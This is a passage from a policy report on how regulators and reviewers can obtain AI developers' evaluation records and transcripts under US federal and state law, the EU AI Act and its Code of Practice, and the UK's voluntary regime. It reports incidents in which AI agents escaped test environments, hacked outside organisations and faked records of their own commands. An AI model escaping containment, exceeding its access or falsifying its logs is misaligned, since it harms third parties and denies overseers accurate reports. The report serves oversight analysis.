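| Voluntary agreement | An agency may ask for what the developer has agreed to share | The developer breaks no law, and the agency goes without |
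| Duty to report | An agency receives the facts that a statute or rule lists | Fines, sometimes a court order |
| Mandatory audit | An auditor, usually one the developer hires, sees the records the audit needs | Fines, or an audit report that discloses the refusal |
| Standing inspection power | Officials may enter, read records and question staff without suspecting an offence | A warrant or court order, fines, sometimes prosecution or loss of a licence |
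| Subpoena | An agency or congressional committee with an open inquiry may demand identified documents and testimony | A court can order compliance, and defying the order is contempt |
| Condition of purchase or release | A buyer or licensing agency may ask for whatever its terms require | The developer loses the sale or may not release the model |

An agency can make a voluntary agreement with a developer quickly, but the developer can still refuse a request without breaking the law. If the developer does answer, the general federal false-statements law applies, and a person who knowingly tells an agency something materially false can go to prison for up to five years. An agency that can't compel records can therefore still benefit from putting direct questions in writing.

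A duty to report mostly gives the government another summary. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national defence, to order developers of the largest models to report the results of their red-team tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The act also gives the president a broader power that Biden's order did not use, which is to inspect companies' "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" when this is necessary to administer the act. A president could try to use this power to inspect evaluation records, but that would be a novel use, and Congress has to renew the power periodically.

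An agency that buys a model can require test records in the contract. In principle, a developer that refuses loses only the sale. But the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). Other developers will have noticed the dispute, although it was about uses of the model rather than test records.

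### Executive Order 14409

Federal review of frontier models currently relies on a voluntary framework, which President Trump set up on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The framework must include terms on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

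The order offers access to the model but doesn't mention the developer's own test records. It also covers only cyber capabilities, not biology or loss of control, where the records matter more.

Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

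The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it is unclear how free developers are to decline. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form". The trade publication TechTarget questions whether it will be voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. If that is right, the government can block a release without having published which records a developer must supply to prevent the block.

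### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework in the summer. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only the participating companies would see the details, citing three people familiar with the discussions.

Some of this is now on record because Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied with a letter and an index of the records it had found. As the news site Bot Mutiny reports in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government is withholding all 30, which come to 60 pages:

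- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners with clearance for early access to a covered model.

The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government had released 132 pages earlier that month, but the commentator Marcus (2026) thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

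The government claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relies on a cybersecurity information-sharing law, the confidentiality of business information, and privileges for legal advice and internal deliberation. Some of this is persuasive, since developers could train their models on a published benchmark, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would show other governments where American defences are weak. Companies may also share less if competitors can request what they hand over. In October the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation and argued for closer collaboration with industry, as Starks (2026) reports in *National cyber director*.

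Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds have urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing.

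The case for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmarks than for the rules. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified. Publishing which records a company must supply, who may read them and how long the government keeps them would give an attacker very little help. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether federal reviewers receive developers' transcripts or only 30 days of access to the model.

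*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes keeping the order and strengthening it. Its main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners.

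This would be an improvement. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also appoint the assessors, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The proposal also doesn't give anyone a right to the developers' own records.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department. The order provides for consultation with the department through NIST but does not mention the center.

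Public documents give few details of what companies hand over. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and not every frontier company signed one. According to the FOIA index, companies also gave the National Cyber Director confidential customer lists, from which officials derived the trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service predicts that participants may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results", but none of these documents shows that a company has handed over transcripts of its own tests.

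Information about the center's independence comes from press reports. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

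If these reports are accurate, the center is a weaker reviewing body, even when developers cooperate fully. Readers can't compare a system card with findings the center never publishes. Developers may hesitate to hand over sensitive records if they don't know which office will read them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could make cooperation mandatory rather than voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would go furthest in giving reviewers access to the underlying records. The description below is based on the text its sponsors released, dated 22 July.

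The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. Section 4 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it has substantially complied with its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result.

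Section 5 adds a second reviewer for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must hire an "independent verification organization" (a "verifier" in this report) licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier assesses whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, and reports at least every six months.

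The annual auditor is entitled to "all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits could slow a large review, since an auditor can't compare hundreds of transcripts from memory. Verifiers get better terms, because restrictions on them must be "narrowly tailored" and verifiers must report any material limit on their access.

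#### Whether it reaches transcripts

Although the bill never uses the word "transcript", a transcript is a record in any ordinary sense, so the argument will be about whether the reviewer reasonably needs it.

The hypothetical developer's released model succeeded in 22 per cent of runs on a virus-related test, while a version with better tools reached 54 per cent in an exploratory session. If the developer's framework promised to test models with the best available tools, the auditor needs the exploratory runs to check whether it did. If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, the developer can argue that an audit of compliance doesn't require them. A verifier has a stronger claim to see the runs, because it can hardly judge from a published score whether the developer's risk monitoring is adequate.

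Officials see less than the private reviewers. The Attorney General and a new under secretary of commerce for AI security may request a verifier's unredacted report and its "supporting materials". That phrase should cover any transcripts the verifier relied on, but probably not the ones it never opened.

For the annual audit, officials get only the report. One clause lets them see it with redactions, but another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The under secretary probably gets the unredacted report and the Attorney General the redacted one, but a developer's lawyers could contest that reading.

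The bill probably gives a right of access to transcripts, though mainly to reviewers the developer hires. It omits several terms that make such a right work in practice. Its only deadline for producing records is "timely", and the developer doesn't have to supply an index of its runs or attest that the records are complete. Developers must keep the materials behind a verifier's report for five years, but the bill imposes no general duty to keep evaluation records until a reviewer asks for them. The Commerce Department could fill some of these gaps for verifiers, because the bill lets it set minimum requirements for their assessments. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding.

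#### Confidentiality, incidents and penalties

Developers must publish both kinds of report within 30 days of receiving them. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other things, but must justify the redactions. Officials who think a redaction in a verifier's report is too broad can have the under secretary review the redaction.

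Verifiers' reports and supporting materials are exempt from FOIA once the under secretary has them. The exemption does not cover annual audits or incident reports, whose protection would depend on FOIA's general exemptions. Developers will probably ask for these to get the same exemption as verifiers' reports.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The term covers theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether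 it involved internal use. This is also summary reporting, though the under secretary can require more by regulation. Large developers must also send a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A developer that violates section 4 or refuses a verifier access faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Over a year, that could reach $365 million, a large sum but one the largest companies could afford. The penalty list in section 5 omits the clauses on keeping records and on government access to supporting materials. A developer that refused the Attorney General access would therefore risk an injunction but apparently no civil penalty, while one that refused a private verifier would risk both. The omission may be a drafting error, since the bill also refers several times to "subsections" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs.

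The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day and prison for wilful violations. But it gives the department no power to inspect a developer, so the secretary would have to rely on incident reports, verifiers' findings and any other information the department received. This procedure would become the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of such a risk, which might rule out another use of export controls like the one in June.

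#### Status and the broader draft

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of 9 September. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the sponsors want a single national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area, including duties to give auditors access to evaluation results. Supporters of state access laws would have to weigh that loss against the federal right.

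Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act. The Congressional Research Service describes the discussion draft of that proposal as covering transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act keeps the transparency and assessment provisions but sets up no separate programme of security testing. It is the more useful bill for reviewers to study because its sponsors have introduced it and its wording on records is specific enough to amend.

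### How bank examiners and drug inspectors get records

Two older federal systems let officials see the records behind a company's own account of itself, and both have worked for decades.

Federal law gives a national bank's examiner the power "to make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. The examiner doesn't need to suspect an offence or show that each file is relevant. A separate provision requires a "full-scope, on-site examination" of insured banks, generally once a year, or every 18 months for some smaller ones. Anyone who corruptly obstructs a federal examination can go to prison for up to five years.

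Banks can tolerate such broad access because the information stays confidential. FOIA specifically exempts examination reports, and a bank that gives its regulator a legally privileged document keeps the privilege against everyone else. An AI statute could copy the privilege protection with little downside, easing developers' fear that documents they share in a review will later be used in a lawsuit.

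But access to evidence doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act on it. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. These findings were confidential, so depositors couldn't act on them.

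The Food and Drug Administration's power is closer to what a reviewer of AI evaluations needs, because it covers the data from particular studies. People who must keep records of drug trials have to let FDA officials "have access to and copy and verify such records" at all reasonable times. When the FDA inspects a prescription-drug factory, the inspection extends to "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" that bear on a violation. It excludes most pricing, sales and personnel data. It also excludes research data, except data on new drugs and certain other products. A similar list of exclusions would answer some of AI developers' objections and still let reviewers see the test records.

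Drug companies must also submit some raw records without being asked. Their applications must include the individual case report forms of patients who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event. The AI equivalent would be submitting the transcripts of every run that crashed, ended in a refusal or set off a monitor. A reviewer would then get those transcripts without having to know that the runs exist.

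The FDA uses its inspection power sparingly. In *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the agency inspected about 1 per cent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. Companies still have a reason to keep good records, since they can't predict which sites the agency will choose.

Refusing an FDA inspection is a crime, but the agency's stronger sanction is its power to refuse approval of the drug. No comparable approval exists for AI models, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any intention of creating one. A law that copied the FDA's right of access without its power over approval would have to rely on fines and court orders.

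### Constitutional limits, trade secrets and public-records law

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches also protects businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects to an inspection. They can get one without suspecting a violation if they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

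The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it listed only four that it had recognised: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels. AI developers probably don't qualify today, though a detailed licensing law might change that. A law would be safer if it let the developer take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before any penalty applies, with a deadline short enough to resolve the objection while the model is still in use.

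Agency subpoenas have to meet a lower standard. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a court will normally enforce an agency's demand for information if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

Trade secret law restricts officials' disclosure of records more than their access to them. Federal employees who disclose a trade secret without authority commit a crime and lose their jobs. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. A company that submits data knowing the law allows disclosure has no such claim. A statute should therefore specify what officials may publish, and do so before they collect any data.

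Developers worry about FOIA because anyone, including a competitor, can file a request. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read it broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The exemption covers, at a minimum, information that a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Access under FOIA also depends on where the records are kept. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never done so, so the Court held that they were not agency records. By the same reasoning, transcripts that officials read on a developer's premises and don't copy would probably stay outside FOIA. This suits developers, but it leaves the agency with little evidence to recheck if someone later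 disputes its findings.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Federal officials can also get records after something has gone wrong. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) says the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

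The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek AI evaluation data under its existing legal authority. In consumer protection cases it generally uses a civil investigative demand, which must describe the documents precisely enough for the company to identify them. The company can ask the agency to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company risks contempt only if it then disobeys the court's order. Documents the FTC obtains this way are exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

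A demand about safety incidents could well include transcripts and internal messages, which no system card contains. If a system card misled customers about a model's safety, the FTC might treat that as deception and ask for the tests behind the card. But the FTC has to connect its inquiry to an unfair or deceptive practice, so it can't investigate solely to check whether a model has crossed a biological threshold.

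Access through an investigation also comes late, because the model has usually been in use for months by the time investigators know what to ask for. A company must preserve relevant documents once it expects an investigation, but it may already have deleted older logs under its ordinary policy. A law that requires developers to keep their evaluation records from the start therefore helps even an agency that only investigates after the fact.

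## Access under European, British and US state law

The European Union can demand a developer's evaluation records even if no incident has occurred, and it can fine a company that refuses. California receives summaries and incident reports, and New York soon will. The UK's AI Security Institute can see evaluation records only if developers agree to share them.

### The European Commission's powers

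The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The duties are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Companies had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission says the AI Office's first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with the company, and that the office may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient.

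The next step is a formal request for records. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act requires a developer to draw up, "or any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for an incomplete or misleading reply.

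If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which software sends queries to a model.)

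That wording doesn't specify how deep the access goes, but the Commission settled much of this in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so the developer can't learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

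The regulation may make experts hard to find. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the most experienced evaluators have worked with the large developers.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving an incomplete answer or withholding access to the model. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases it can block a model before opening formal proceedings.

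### Whether these powers reach transcripts

Neither article mentions transcripts. The documentation the Act requires includes a description of the developer's evaluation strategies and results, which is another summary. To get transcripts, the Commission would have to rely on the phrase "any additional information".

The Commission should usually be able to obtain test transcripts under the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and document their adversarial testing, and the Commission can hardly judge from a description alone whether the testing was adequate. A developer could still argue that a sample is enough, or that the transcripts of a particular test aren't "necessary".

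In the earlier hypothetical case, the developer published a 22 per cent success rate and left out an exploratory session that reached 54 per cent. The Commission could ask for an index of every run and then for the transcripts it wanted. A developer that left the session out of the index would risk a fine even if the omission was careless, because Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent. The threat of a fine therefore partly substitutes for a completeness attestation. But the Commission has to word its request broadly, because a developer asked only for "final evaluation results" could leave out the session and still give a complete answer.

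Article 92 covers access to the model, so it is poorly suited to obtaining the developer's old test records. Evaluators would produce their own transcripts, though access to the hosting infrastructure might reveal some earlier logs. The article mentions the developer's internal testing only as a subject that the AI Office may discuss before requesting access. Still, by using both articles, the Commission could read the records of a test and then repeat it.

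The two articles don't let officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff, as US bank examiners can. They also don't require a developer to keep its transcripts in case somebody asks for them.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. It may also face more requests for information and model access, according to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen.

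Before releasing a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and how the scores compare with any human baseline. STREAM asks developers to publish much of this information. The Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can include full records of an agent's run. The developer must add any run that is important for understanding a risk, and provide more random samples if the AI Office asks.

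The AI Office therefore receives some raw evidence without a formal request, but five samples support only a very weak estimate of the fault rate. If all five are faultless, the AI Office can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 45 per cent. The developer also draws the samples, and without an index the AI Office can't check which runs they came from. The samples are probably most useful for showing officials what records exist, so that they can write a better request under Article 91.

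Signatories must also report serious incidents. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause, and the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years. According to the Code's recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, record-keeping should start before an incident occurs, because information about it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company notices the problem.

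The Code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for developers that have already shown the model is comparably safe or that can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators may get access to the model's internals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, as far as security allows. They may also see documentation such as the system prompt, training data and earlier test results.

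Outside evaluators may see less of the developer's own testing than the AI Office does, because earlier results are not transcripts. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" access under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these three standards to their three access levels. On this reading, only the "more innovative" standard includes the developer's transcripts.

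### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the new powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organisations.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had requested information from more than 30 AI companies by 1 September. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, states that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests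 covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

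The July regulation lets the Commission demand information, including records, and evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings, which can lead to a fine.

#### The argument that testing is exempt

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and both escapes happened during testing. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act as "product legislation", built around when a product reaches the market. Gori says experts haven't agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

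The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this, because a developer must inform the Commission once it knows that a model under development will be among the most advanced. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

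The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a company does to gather data about how a system performs outside the laboratory. The agents reached real organisations, but an agent's escape from a simulated environment may not fit that definition.

The exemption is a weak reason to withhold test records for a model that the developer later releases in the EU. The developer relies on those tests to show that it evaluated the model, so the Commission needs the records to check compliance. The exemption is a much stronger reason to withhold records for a model that the developer never releases.

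How well officials can use even a clear legal power depends on what they know and how many staff they have. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone.

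### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties relevant to reviewers apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far it involved outside evaluators. It also sends quarterly summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

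SB 53 doesn't give any official or auditor a right to inspect the records behind these summaries. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but has no duty to show it to the state. The hypothetical developer could report its 22 per cent and withhold the exploratory runs, unless it had promised more in its own framework.

Officials might still obtain the records through an investigation. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general has a general power to subpoena records when investigating. Like the Federal Trade Commission, the attorney general would need some reason to start an investigation. An employee might supply that reason, because SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing risk when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney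 general. Employees may well be the state's best chance of learning that a summary hides an important result.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies involved. They may care more that a court case would be public.

#### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside the reporting duty

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

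1. unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

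Goyal and colleagues write that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in July 2026, did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of critical incident.

The fourth is less clear. The agents faked records of their own commands, but the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion for tests doesn't apply. The regulator would also have to show that the agents were subverting OpenAI's controls and that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably dispute both.

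Under the EU's Code, a company has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. California could add a similar category, or require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system. Either change would give officials an early reason to ask for the transcripts.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it is quite similar to California's SB 53, except that it requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

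The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to reviewers. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the tests, and to keep those records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. The amended law follows California's approach much more closely. Either state could still add a duty to keep records or a right to inspect them, unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would block new state duties.

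### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute shows that a reviewer can do a lot without legal powers. The people who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter held it up as a model for the AI Office, while noting that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They credited its success to unusually high pay for technical staff, fast recruitment and a team that approaches candidates directly. It has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

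Staff like these can find problems that a less expert regulator would miss, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. But the institute still depends on each company for access and time. Charnock and colleagues report that it had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer offers a week and no internal records, the institute can either accept those terms or not test the model.

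A developer can also refuse access altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (9 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to "a top British AI safety institute". Semafor didn't name the institute, but the description fits the AI Security Institute. The article gave no reason for the refusal, and Anthropic may have had a good one. Anthropic said the same day that it would give "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, so it wasn't rejecting outside review in general.

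The refusal raised fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review frontier models. The institute could not demand an explanation, order the company to hand over its test records or impose a penalty. The European Commission could have fined the company if it had refused a valid request under Article 91 or 92. But the Commission has not yet shown that it can use its powers as skilfully as the institute uses the access that companies give it voluntarily. A government designing a reviewing body would want staff like the institute's, with legal powers like the Commission's.

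### The regimes compared

| Regime | Records covered | Trigger | Confidentiality | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Required documentation and other information needed to assess compliance, probably including transcripts | A Commission request; no incident necessary | Officials must protect business secrets; the developer may have to justify each claim of secrecy | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
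| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model, with up to employee-level access; only indirectly the developer's own test records | Insufficient information under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate | Outside experts must keep what they see confidential | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report with at least five random samples per relevant evaluation; incident reports | A model release, or a serious incident (2 to 15 days) | The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply | No separate fine, but the Commission considers the Code's commitments when it sets fines under the Act |
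| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports; no right to transcripts | A model release, every three months for internal use, or a critical incident (15 days or 24 hours) | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly as in California, with a more detailed framework | Broadly as in California, but 72 hours for incidents | Broadly as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
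| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer's consent | Whatever the parties agree | None |

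## Access by contract and industry rules

Where no law gives reviewers a right to a developer's records, the developer can still grant one by signing a contract with an evaluator, making a public commitment, or joining an industry body whose rules bind every member.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who pays | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an evaluator | The evaluator, in court or arbitration | Usually the developer, though some evaluators refuse its money | The contract expires, or one side uses a termination clause |
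| Public commitment | Nobody directly, though an agency can act if the promise misleads customers | The developer | The company announces a change or quietly does less |
| Rule of an industry body | The body, through fines, suspension or expulsion | The members, through fees | The developer leaves, or the members change the rule |

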